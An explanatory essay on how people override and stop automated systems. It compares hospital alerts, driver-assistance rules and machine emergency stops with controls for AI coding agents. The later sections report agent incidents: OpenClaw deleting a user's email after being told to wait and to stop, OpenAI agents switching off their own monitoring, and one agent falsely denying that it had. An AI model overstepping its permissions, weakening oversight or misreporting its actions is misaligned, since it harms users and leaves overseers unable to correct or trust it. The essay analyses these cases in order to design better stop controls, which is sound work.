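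The first possibility is a serious concern. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a US health agency's summary of the Strom trial, says that clinicians ignore many warnings, especially those that seem unimportant to them. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied a hospital in Sapporo where overriding an alert required a password. In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, they warn that too many alerts can lead doctors to override important ones too. Typing a password takes more effort than clicking a button and shows who is at the keyboard, but someone who types it several times a day may stop thinking about it.

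It may therefore help to save strong confirmations for rare cases. In a review of hard stops covered by TechTarget, one study attributed clinicians' acceptance of the alerts to how rarely they appeared. The reviewers thought hard stops had an important role, but wanted hospitals to look carefully for possible harms and involve users in the design.

Much of the research on alerts is weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that most did not meet its quality criteria. Only two of the 13 randomised trials kept the people enrolling participants from knowing which group the next participant would join.

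### Where does confirmation belong?

An off switch lets a person stop something the computer is doing. The hospital alert resisted something a person wanted to do, so it is closer to a steering wheel that stiffens when a driver starts a dangerous lane change.

The trial's percentages don't transfer to stop controls, since a doctor may have ten minutes to reconsider and a driver only one second. But the trial does show that inconvenience can prevent justified overrides as well as mistaken ones. There is no obvious reason a laborious stop control would be better at deterring only the mistakes.

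In most cases, a system should require confirmation to start or continue, but let a person stop it with a single action. If a machine requires a second press before it starts moving, or a hospital requires a reason before it supplies a risky combination of drugs, the main drawback is normally a short delay. Requiring the same evidence before a stop lets the danger continue while the person provides it.

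This depends on the system having a safe state, a condition it can stay in after stopping without causing further harm. A robot arm that has stopped moving is usually in one. A car at 130 km/h whose automation has just switched off isn't, and neither is a patient without an urgently needed antibiotic. If one dose carries little risk, a hospital could supply the patient's first dose immediately and ask a pharmacist to approve the rest.

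There is a good case for the Level 3 car confirming that the driver is holding the wheel before the system switches off. But instead of ignoring a single tap on the off switch, the car could respond with a transition demand, as it already does to a light press on the brake, and keep driving until the driver takes hold of the wheel.

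## When may the system take control back?

The designer has to decide when the system may start steering again after a driver overrides it. If it resumes too early, it undoes what the driver just did. If it resumes late or not at all, a driver who thinks it is back on may let go of the wheel while nothing is steering the car.

Carmakers use three rules for lane centring. The system can stay on and keep helping while yielding to the driver's steering. It can pause and then resume by itself when the driver stops steering. Or it can stay off until the driver switches it on again.

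### How does one manoeuvre go under each rule?

Suppose a driver is passing a lorry at 110 km/h, and the lorry's wheels are touching the line between the lanes. The driver moves half a metre away from the lorry, stays there for seven seconds and then steers back to the middle of the lane. If the car is 1.8 m wide and the lane is 3.5 m wide, moving over leaves only 35 cm to spare on the far side.

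This table follows the manoeuvre under each rule, using the carmakers' systems that IIHS tested as examples.

| | Stays on and yields (Ford, Nissan) | Pauses and resumes (General Motors) | Stays off (Tesla) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the lorry | The driver and the system both steer | Only the driver steers | Only the driver steers |
| If the driver lets go there | The car moves back to the middle of the lane | The car goes wherever it is pointing | The car goes wherever it is pointing |
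| Back in the middle of the lane | The system is still on | The system returns, sometimes after a lag | The driver has to switch the system on |
| Likely mode confusion | Thinking the car will hold its new position | Thinking the system is on when it has paused, or off when it has returned | Thinking the system has returned |

With a system that stays on, the mistake is fairly harmless because the car is still in its lane, though half a metre closer to the lorry than the driver wanted. With the other two systems, a car pointing 1° away from the lorry would reach the far edge of the lane in about two-thirds of a second.

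A system that pauses is also harder to learn. Mueller and colleagues note that the General Motors system resumes only if it can detect the lane lines. If the driver finishes passing a lorry where the lines have worn away, lane centring stays off, even if it came back after every other lorry that day.

An advantage of the Tesla rule is that the wheel never moves unexpectedly after an override. But the cruise control keeps running, so the car feels much the same, and some drivers crashed after cancelling the automatic steering without noticing.

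A system that pauses also needs a way to tell when the driver has finished. Low torque on the wheel is not a reliable sign, because keeping a car parallel to the lane lines on a straight road takes almost no force. A system that resumed whenever the torque fell would steer the car back towards the lorry when the driver was only halfway past it. Waiting until the car is in the middle of the lane avoids this. UNECE also requires manufacturers of Level 2 systems to prevent rapid switching between active and stand-by modes. They can do this by making the conditions for resuming stricter than those for pausing.

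The same regulation requires the car to show the driver whether the system is active or on stand-by, but a visual signal may be enough, and a driver squeezing past a lorry is unlikely to be looking at the dashboard.

As an invented example, suppose that drivers override lane centring 1,000 times, 900 deliberately and 100 by accident. If the system stays off, drivers fail to notice 5 of the accidental overrides and forget to switch it back on after 9 of the deliberate ones, which leaves 14 cars with nobody steering. If the system resumes by itself, it comes back too early after 18 of the deliberate overrides. Resuming goes wrong more often here, but it can still be the better rule, because the driver is still steering when the system returns too early and can easily push back if the override force is low.

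### Do drivers behave differently when the system stays on?

Drivers would make fewer of these mistakes if they knew which rule their car followed. But most of the 1,260 owners whom Mueller and colleagues surveyed assumed that their system stayed on while they steered, whether or not it did.

The participants were regular users who could read the display. To take part, they had to find the symbols for the set speed, a detected vehicle ahead and active steering support in a picture of a dashboard. As many people failed this test as passed it. If the people who passed can still be wrong about what happens when they steer, a dashboard symbol is probably a poor way to teach drivers the rule.

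The four groups had similar beliefs but gave different answers about what they would do in an uneasy situation. This table shows how many owners said they would keep both hands off the wheel while passing a pickup and trailer.

| System | Pickup touching the lane line | Pickup weaving in and out of its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla (stays off) | 8% | 9% |
| General Motors (pauses and resumes) | 10% | 11% |
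| Ford (stays on) | 7% | 7% |
| Nissan (stays on) | 4% | 3% |

After adjusting for how often people usually drove hands-free, Mueller and colleagues found that owners of the systems that stay on were 40% less likely to keep their hands off the wheel when the pickup was touching the line, and 48% less likely when it was weaving. The 95% confidence intervals were wide (9% to 61% and 22% to 67%). On a clear road, there was almost no difference.

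In absolute terms, the gap was only about 3.5 percentage points when the pickup was touching the line and 5 points when it was weaving, because most owners of every system said they would hold the wheel. The difference between hands-free systems and ones that require a hand on the wheel doesn't seem to explain the gap. Ford and General Motors both allow hands-free driving on some roads, yet Ford owners were less likely than GM owners to keep their hands off. Nissan and Tesla both require hands on the wheel, yet Nissan owners were less likely than Tesla owners to keep their hands off.

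Mueller and colleagues put the General Motors and Tesla owners in one group, so their main analysis doesn't compare systems that pause and then resume automatically with systems that stay off. The table shows no sign that automatic resumption made General Motors owners more willing to hold the wheel.

Owners of systems that stay on were also 26% to 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, depending on the situation. The analysis adjusted for what each person said they would do without the system, so it is less likely that the difference arose just because Ford and Nissan attract people who like to keep their distance.

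Even so, these are stated intentions, and the owners weren't randomly assigned to their cars. For example, half of the Ford owners had a large electric pickup, which leaves less room in the lane.

Mueller's explanation is that people steer less when they have to keep reactivating the system, but only a small minority of owners in any group said that their system switched off fully when they steered. Owners may have learned to steer less without being able to say why, which is roughly what Mueller proposes, or the groups of buyers may have differed from the start. A carmaker could find out by randomly assigning owners of the same model one of two versions of the software and recording how often they steered.

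### How did Tesla compare with other carmakers?

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other Level 2 systems by driving the cars. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to steer, and their attempts switched Autosteer off. The other systems suspended lane centring and then reactivated it automatically. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's design can discourage drivers from getting involved.

This is good evidence of how the cars behaved in 2024. The conclusion about discouraging drivers is plausible, but the comparison didn't measure it. NHTSA's description of the other systems also differs slightly from IIHS's, which found that the Ford and Nissan systems stayed on throughout. The two organisations may have tested different cars, or they may have described the same behaviour differently, since a system that yields completely feels much like one that has paused.

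Tesla's approach had not changed by 2025, at least in Europe, where Euro NCAP found that the Model S still resisted the driver and then disengaged. The IIHS results for the other three makers date from 2024, and software updates could have changed their systems since.

An update like that could itself cause mode confusion, because the car would no longer follow the rule its driver had learned. Someone who rents a car or drives a relative's has the same problem. In its introduction to Regulation 171, UNECE proposes a uniform standard for how Level 2 systems signal their modes and respond to overrides, so that drivers can move safely between makes.

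### Why do the brake and the accelerator have different rules?

UNECE's Level 2 regulation sets different conditions for the system's return depending on what the driver did.

| What happens | What the system may do next | Paragraph of Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| The driver accelerates harder than the system | Control of speed resumes by itself | 5.5.3.4.1.3 |
| The driver brakes harder than the system | Control of speed stays off until the driver takes a separate action | 5.5.3.4.1.1 |
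| The driver steers | The system may stay on if the driver's input has priority | 5.5.3.4.1 |
| Automatic emergency braking stops the car | Control of speed stays off until the driver gives an input | 5.5.3.3.4 |
| The driver switches the system off | No other system may take over continuous steering or speed control by itself | 5.5.2.2 |

For steering, UNECE doesn't specify how or when assistance should return, so all three rules for lane centring appear to be allowed.

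UNECE doesn't explain why it treats the pedals differently, but the likely reason is what the car does when the system takes back control. A driver who presses the accelerator is usually going faster than the system would. When they lift their foot, the system slows the car to its set speed and resumes keeping a gap to the vehicle ahead. If the system stayed off, a driver used to that gap might wait for the car to brake when it no longer would.

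Suppose a driver slows from 110 to 80 km/h because they have seen a deer beside the road. If the system took control back as soon as they released the brake pedal, accelerating at 1.5 m/s² would return the car to 110 km/h in less than six seconds. The driver may have braked for something the system hasn't detected, so it is reasonable for the system to wait until the driver confirms that the road is clear.

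The system can still surprise drivers when it resumes after they accelerate, because it returns to the current maximum speed, which may have fallen in the meantime. If a driver had set 110 km/h, accelerated to 120 and passed a sign for 90, the car would slow by 30 km/h instead of 10 when they lifted their foot. UNECE requires the car to signal a change of limit with a sound or vibration, but lets drivers turn this signal off permanently.

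The four American systems in the owner survey follow the same pattern, although UN rules don't apply in the United States. According to Mueller and colleagues, pressing the accelerator overrides all four only until the driver releases it, while pressing the brake switches off all their support, including steering. UNECE Regulation 171 requires the brake to override only the control of speed. Switching everything off is easier to remember, but a driver who brakes in a bend also loses steering support.

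The emergency braking rule applies to a car that has stopped completely. The cause of the emergency may still be in front of the car, possibly a person who has fallen below the camera's view. The driver can look for anyone or anything there before moving off.

These paragraphs come from the original 2024 text of Regulation 171. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft that extends hands-off driving and manoeuvres the system starts itself, and sent it for a vote in June. At that meeting, Norway's representative worried that such systems might come too close to automated driving. Hands-off driving also makes it harder for drivers to notice that the system has resumed, because they can't feel it through the wheel.

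### When may a Level 3 car start driving again?

Under the Level 3 rule in Regulation 157, a driver who holds the wheel and steers past the threshold switches the system off, and only a deliberate action can switch it on again. This makes sense because knowing which mode the car is in matters much more at Level 3 than at Level 2. A Level 2 driver should watch the road whether lane centring is on or paused. A Level 3 driver may look away when the system is on but has to drive when it is off, and a system that paused and resumed by itself would keep switching the driver between the two.

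The driver also cannot tell the car to carry on after an accidental touch of the brake. The touch triggers a transition demand, which UNECE allows to end only when the system switches off or a minimum risk manoeuvre begins. The driver therefore has to take over and then reactivate the system. The driver would have to do the same if the car responded to a single tap on the off switch with a transition demand. The demand would still be safer than switching off at once, but it would be more of a nuisance than a warning the driver could dismiss.

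After an emergency manoeuvre, the Level 3 rule is the opposite of the Level 2 one. Once the danger has passed, paragraph 5.3.3.1 requires the system to continue operating, and the regulation allows a stopped car to drive off again automatically. The system is responsible for checking the road, and if it switched off after every hard stop, it could leave a stationary car in a motorway lane whose driver was watching a film. After a collision, the car must also issue a transition demand.

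UNECE is much stricter when the car has stopped itself because nobody took over. At the end of this minimum risk manoeuvre, the system switches off, the hazard lights stay on and the car may not move without manual input. Under paragraph 5.5.5, the driver can't reactivate the system until they restart the car.

This is probably because such a stop is evidence of a serious problem. Unless the car has a severe fault, the manoeuvre begins only after the driver has not responded to a transition demand for at least ten seconds. The driver may be asleep or ill, and someone who has just woken up could press the "on" button without thinking. Having to restart the car makes that less likely, although it doesn't show that the person is fit to drive.

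The wording covers "any minimum risk manoeuvre", so it seems to apply even if the driver takes over before the car has stopped. A driver who was only a few seconds late would then have to drive manually until they found somewhere to stop and restart. That is a harsh penalty for a small delay, but it gives people a reason to respond promptly. UNECE's rule for Level 2 drivers is more lenient. It doesn't require manufacturers to lock them out for the rest of the journey until their inattention has made the car begin stopping itself more than once.

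### Why can't a Level 3 car fall back to lane centring?

When a Level 3 system switches off, paragraph 6.2.6 forbids lane centring from taking over automatically. This may seem wasteful, since the car still has the equipment to help steer, and the simulator experiments showed that drivers can run wide when strong steering support disappears.

Lane centring and Level 3 automation look alike from the driver's seat, because in both cases the wheel moves by itself and the car stays in its lane. A driver who didn't notice the change from Level 3 to lane centring could go back to watching a film while legally in charge of the car. UNECE requires Level 2 systems to have a status display that drivers can't mistake for that of an automated system, but the display helps only drivers who look at it.

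Drivers who want lane centring can still switch it on themselves. This takes one more press, which is some evidence that they know which system they are now using. The extra press seems a small burden for a driver who has deliberately switched off Level 3.

The car industry has wanted for years to relax the ban on other continuous functions starting automatically after a Level 3 system switches off. CLEPA and OICA's *UN R157* (2020) proposed allowing this, but the ban was still in the 2023 version of the regulation.

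The same argument has come up over the new UN rules for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a December 2025 proposal from Germany and the UK to let automated systems fall back to assisted driving. In May 2026, the UN group drafting the rules listed such transitions among the items needing amendment or improvement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the UN adopted the rules in June 2026 and that they are due to take effect in January 2027.

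When a driver has responded to a transition demand, a good compromise could be for the car to offer lane centring and wait for them to accept. It could do this because their hands are already on the wheel and it has confirmed that they are attentive. The driver would get help quickly, but would have to agree to supervise it first.

### What happens after an emergency stop on a machine?

ISO's standard for emergency stops and the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) both require the stop command on a factory machine to stay in force after someone lets go of the button, until a person deliberately resets the button. The reset must not restart the machine. It only allows someone to restart it with a separate start command.

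Suppose a worker stops a conveyor to free a trapped sleeve. A colleague at the other end notices that the stop button is pressed in and twists it to release it. If that restarted the conveyor, it would pull the worker's arm in. If restarting requires a separate step, the conveyor stays still, and the colleague has another chance to look along it before pressing start.

The Level 2 rule for braking is similar: releasing the pedal doesn't restore automatic speed control. Lane centring is different, because it may resume as soon as the driver stops steering. A conveyor can safely stay stopped until someone checks it, as a coding agent often can, but a car travelling at 110 km/h needs constant steering.

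## How do people stop software agents, and when does stopping fail?

Software agents are usually easier to resume safely than to stop in time. If the agent asks for permission, the user can refuse an action before it starts. Otherwise the user has to interrupt the agent while it is working, which doesn't always stop everything it has started.

### What controls do agents offer?

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users could avoid these prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, which takes work to configure, or by turning on an option named "dangerously skip permissions".

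In August 2026, Anthropic made a third option, auto mode, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automatic classifier, rather than the user, checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. The user can also press Escape at any point to interrupt the agent and give it new instructions.

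OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The user can stop it with a Stop button on its web page or by sending "/stop" in a chat. The "/stop" command ends the current run, deletes queued messages and stops any helper agents the run has started, but it doesn't stop background processes. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* tells users to ask the agent to kill those. A user who has just stopped an agent because it was misbehaving therefore has to rely on the same agent to stop its background processes.

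OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes an automatic check that can stop an agent without any action by the user. The check reviews the model's reasoning and actions, and can end the conversation if the agent seems to have misinterpreted its instructions in a serious matter, such as deleting data. Because the check runs while the agent works, the agent may finish the deletion before it is stopped. OpenAI warns that the check can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and still recommends human approval for consequential actions.

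Users can stop some browser agents by taking over the browser, as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent allowed when it launched in July 2025. They can also revoke an agent's access to a service, for example by disconnecting it from an email account.

| Control | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing permission | One action, before it starts | Anything the user has approved in advance |
| Interrupt key, stop button or stop command | The agent's current run | Background processes, and requests the agent has already sent |
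| Taking over the browser | The agent's clicks and typing there | The agent's work outside the browser |
| Revoking access | New requests to one service | Work on the user's own computer |
| Killing every process on the computer | Everything running there | Jobs the agent has started on other computers |

### How often do people step in?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other developers had built on Anthropic's models. Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions one by one but interrupted the agent more often.

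| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action runs without approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

The newer users in the first row had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times, and the experienced ones about 750 times. Some of the difference may be because people who dislike supervising an agent stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

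Experienced users seem to supervise the agent much as a driver supervises lane centring, by letting it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. They make fewer decisions this way, but it only works if they are watching, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed. Another Anthropic figure has the same problem. Interventions by the company's own staff fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3 over several months. The agent may have needed less correction, or people may have been paying less attention.

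The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so the user is often still at the screen when the agent finishes. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Few people will watch an agent for that long. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when needed. If an engineer cycled through four sessions, watching each for a minute, a mistake could go unseen for three minutes.

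An agent can do a lot of damage before a user stops it. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation about Claude Code. At that rate, about 470 files a second, a user who pressed Escape after ten seconds would still have lost more than 4,600 files. For actions this fast, something has to check the command before it runs.

### What does a 97% approval rate prove?

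Permission prompts are the oldest check of this kind, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of them. Anthropic earlier reported 93%. As with hospital alerts, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people click "approve" without reading.

Suppose two users each get 10,000 approval prompts, 50 of them for dangerous commands. One user reads everything and rejects all 50, along with 250 harmless commands that weren't what they wanted. The other reads nothing and rejects 300 at random. Both approve 97% of their prompts, but the careful user lets through no dangerous commands and the careless one lets through 48 or 49.

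*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that changes in behaviour as people gain experience matter more than the headline approval rate. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting a task, so people do push back when asked about the whole approach. That is thirteen times the rejection rate for commands, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, so the difference doesn't measure how much more carefully users read plans.

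Many users have set their agents to ask for permission less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off completely.

To measure attention directly, researchers have to plant a command they know is dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it was measuring. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

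| Who blocked the dangerous command | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 |
| Only auto mode | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have stopped only six more than auto mode alone.

Testers also did worse as they saw more prompts, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this kind of decline approval fatigue. Fatigue can't be the whole problem, though, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Part of the decline could also occur because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than people who read the prompts.

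Real users may face more prompts than these testers did. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If they got one prompt every two minutes, they would make 600 decisions a week.

The experiment is good evidence that a prompt often fails to make people read. The 13.6% figure is less reliable, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer might be quicker to notice a command that would delete their own work.

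The comparison with auto mode is also incomplete because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, but some of those blocks are presumably correct.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users had chosen their own modes and may have used them for different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

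Auto mode is probably an improvement for people who had turned off all the checks or approved everything by habit. It is worse for the minority who read each prompt carefully, if they don't notice that the default has changed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of its growing abilities. Choosing the default is one of the most powerful such decisions, since many people never change it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

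Switching between modes can also cause mode confusion. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside the user's broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python program, so that the classifier can check those commands. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode, so someone who leaves because they want to approve everything themselves may find that Python commands now run with no check.

### Why did OpenClaw keep deleting email after its user said stop?

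In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved. It started deleting messages anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, while Goldman (2026), in Fortune, reports that it deleted her entire inbox.

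Two separate things went wrong. First, the agent lost the instruction to wait. Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), says her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary so that the model has room to continue. The summary apparently left out her instruction.

The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. If Yue is right, those tests couldn't have revealed the problem, because the inbox was too small to fill the model's memory. OpenAI has found a related weakness in its own models, which retained instructions less well during long runs.

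When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). The reply is only weak evidence against her explanation, because the question told the agent what the instruction had been, and because a model's account of why it did something is unreliable.

The agent then failed to stop. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, Yue told it "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The screenshot that Willison describes shows the agent continuing to run commands, including one with a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old.

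OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made after the incident, helps explain this by showing the old and new rules. Before the change, the software recognised "/stop" and six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The whole message had to match one of these, ignoring capitalisation and spaces at either end. None of Yue's messages matched, and even "Stop!" would have failed because of the exclamation mark.

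The software handles a recognised stop command itself and ends the run, whatever the model is doing. It passes any other message to the model as ordinary text. The run then stops only if the model understands the message and complies.

An ordinary message may also arrive late. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes several settings for messages that a user sends while the agent is busy. Under the current default, "steer", the model receives the message only after it has finished the commands it is already running, and OpenClaw's *Steering queue* confirms that steering doesn't interrupt a running tool. Under "followup" and "collect", the message waits until the whole run has ended. If Yue's agent was running a single command that looped through her inbox, even "steer" would have delivered "STOP OPENCLAW" only after the loop had finished.

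Yue could have stopped the agent from her phone by sending only the word "stop", but she had no reason to know that adding another word would turn the command into a suggestion. She ran to the computer instead. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent that she couldn't stop it until she killed all the processes on the machine.

OpenClaw's developers responded quickly with a test version numbered for 24 February, the day after Yue's post. It recognised about a dozen more English phrases as stop commands, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and added stop commands in several other languages. It also ignored punctuation at the end of a message. The first draft of the change still treated "do not do that" as ordinary text, but the OpenClaw (2026) release notes list it as a stop command.

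A stop command must still be the entire message. This prevents "stop including newsletters in the summary" from ending the run, but a frightened person could easily write "stop, you're deleting the wrong emails," which doesn't count.

### What if the agent treats an instruction as permission?

Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 involved a different failure. Nobody told the agents to stop, but they weakened the monitoring that might have alerted someone to stop them.

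On 3 October, an agent using the model GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. During an earlier search of old messages on the workplace chat app Slack, someone had told it not to send any messages. The agent treated this instruction as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

OpenAI discovered the other case three days later. An agent using GPT-6 Astra was moving a program to a new system and had a reference version to copy from. It removed the program's monitoring so that the new version would match the reference, then falsely told the user that it had not.

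In both cases the agent considered whether to keep the safeguard, then took a routine coding instruction as permission to weaken it. People who give an instruction about one task rarely list everything it doesn't cover. Yue's agent lost a restriction it should have kept, whereas the GPT-6.1 Sol agent here applied a restriction too widely and so removed a safeguard.

The false denial is the more worrying part for anyone who supervises agents, because a user who suspects a problem will often ask the agent about it before deciding whether to stop it. In this case, the answer would have reassured them. The record of what the agent changed is much better evidence than the agent's own report.

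OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon also found that agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of cases, across thousands of test runs. The rate in ordinary use could be much higher or lower, depending on how often real tasks give an agent reason to overstep.

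*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and some form of deception. The catalogue includes only incidents that people noticed and reported, so it can't measure how common such behaviour is, and it is most likely to miss successful deception.

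### How often do people stop agents by accident?

There is very little evidence about accidental interruptions of software agents. Anthropic's interruption rates don't separate deliberate key presses from accidental ones. Accidents are possible because the Escape key also closes menus and cancels commands in many other programs, and people press it out of habit.

OpenClaw's release notes mention a Mac bug that affected people typing Chinese, Japanese or Korean. They often press Return to confirm a character, and this could send the message before they had finished writing it. The developers fixed the bug in the same release that added the new stop phrases. An unfinished message would normally just confuse the agent. But under OpenClaw's "interrupt" setting, any new message ends the current run, so sending one early would have been an accidental disengagement.

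OpenClaw's list of stop words may be another clue. The original six included "wait", but later documentation leaves it out without explanation. One possible reason is that people often send "wait" by itself while they think of what to write next, without wanting the agent to abandon its work.

Companies could estimate the number of accidental stops from their logs by counting how often a user interrupts an agent and then immediately tells it to carry on. Some of those users will have stopped it deliberately to check something, so the count would be an upper estimate of the accidental stops that people notice. It would miss the stops that users don't notice at the time, which they may discover only hours later when they come back for the finished work.

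## How should stopping, confirmation and resumption be set for software agents?

Accidentally stopping a software agent usually does little harm, so by the formula for the best threshold, an agent should be much easier to stop than a car's automation. Other lessons from vehicles and machines apply less consistently to agents.

| Lesson from vehicles and machines | Does it apply to software agents? |
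|---|---|
| One action should be enough to stop a machine | Yes, in most cases |
| A harder or longer push is better evidence of intent | Hardly, since a key press is the same however frightened the user is |
| The driver can feel what the system is doing | No, so the designer has to add a preview or a delay |
| A partial disengagement is easy to miss | Yes, because an agent may have started other agents and background jobs |
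| The system may resume by itself | Rarely, since nothing drifts out of its lane while the agent is paused |
| The driver can correct a mistake by steering back | Only if the action can be undone |

A driver holding the wheel feels it begin to turn before the car has moved far, but an agent's user often sees a command at about the moment it runs and can't take back an email once it has been sent.

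### When is it harmful to stop at once?

Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database table by copying each record and deleting the original. If it stops after 600, a website that reads only one of the tables will be missing hundreds of customers.

Databases can prevent half-finished changes by grouping changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. When the user presses stop, the software should finish or reverse the current transaction and start nothing new. The designer also needs to set a time limit, because otherwise an hour-long transaction could delay the stop by up to an hour.

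A task that involves several companies can't usually be one transaction. If an agent has booked a flight and is halfway through booking a hotel, no single database covers both bookings. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that prepare a compensating action for each step and run these actions in reverse order after a failure. In this example, the system would cancel the hotel, then the flight. The traveller may still lose a cancellation fee.

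Equipment can also need an orderly stop. If an agent controls a heater and a pump in a laboratory, cutting the power to both may leave hot liquid in a pipe. The safe sequence might be to turn off the heater and run the pump until the pipe cools. An ordinary controller, not the agent, should carry out that sequence so that the stop still works if the agent fails.

The defence company Anduril's task manager immediately cancels a task that has not yet gone to an agent, according to the company's *CancelTask*. Once an agent has the task, the agent decides whether cancellation is possible and must explain any refusal. This is risky if a general AI model runs the agent. It would be safer for people to list the uninterruptible operations in advance.

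### What should the stop button do?

A person who presses stop may want to pause the agent and look at what it is doing, give it something else to do, cancel the task, undo everything it has done, or remove all its access. Each of these needs its own command.

| Command | What must happen inside the system | Where to enforce it | Resulting safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The software blocks new actions, finishes or reverses the current one, and saves the agent's progress | Outside the model | Nothing changes, and the work can continue |
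| Redirect | The software pauses the agent, and the model makes a new plan from the user's message | The pause outside the model, though the new plan depends on the model | The agent stays paused until it has a new plan |
| Cancel | The software discards planned actions and stops queued jobs, background processes and helper agents | Outside the model, including at other services | No further changes, but earlier ones remain |
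| Undo | The software restores saved copies or runs compensating actions | Outside the model, using copies made beforehand | The earlier state, as far as it is recoverable |
| Revoke access | Services reject the agent's credentials and any derived from them | At each service | The agent can't change anything there, even if it is still running |

A single stop button should pause the agent and all its helpers, then offer the other four commands. Pausing does the least damage if someone presses the button by accident. Cancelling the task would throw away the plan, and an undo could erase an afternoon of good work. Someone who wants to cancel loses very little by pausing first.

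When a user pauses an agent, the software should also record the interruption. *AgentScope 1.0* (2025) describes a framework for building agents that can save a half-finished reply or tool result in the agent's memory, with a note that the user interrupted it. Without the note, the model could later treat half a list of files as the whole list.

Redirecting depends most on the model. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 165 web tasks and added a requirement when each was about 60% of the way through. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 55% of the revised tasks, but would have met the full requirements in only 13% without the added message. The other models completed between 23% and 44%. Some failures must be due to the difficulty of the tasks themselves, and newer models probably do better. Even so, a user who redirects an agent away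 from something dangerous should see its new plan before it acts.

### Why enforce a stop outside the model?

A model that reads "stop" as an ordinary message may misunderstand it or receive it too late, as happened with OpenClaw. Software around the model can block its actions even if the model doesn't follow the instruction, but that software has faults too.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks for building agents. The main tests used small scripted programs with no AI model, so any failure came from the framework. All six could report that a run had been cancelled and then let one of its actions go through. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when a tool was running on a separate thread.

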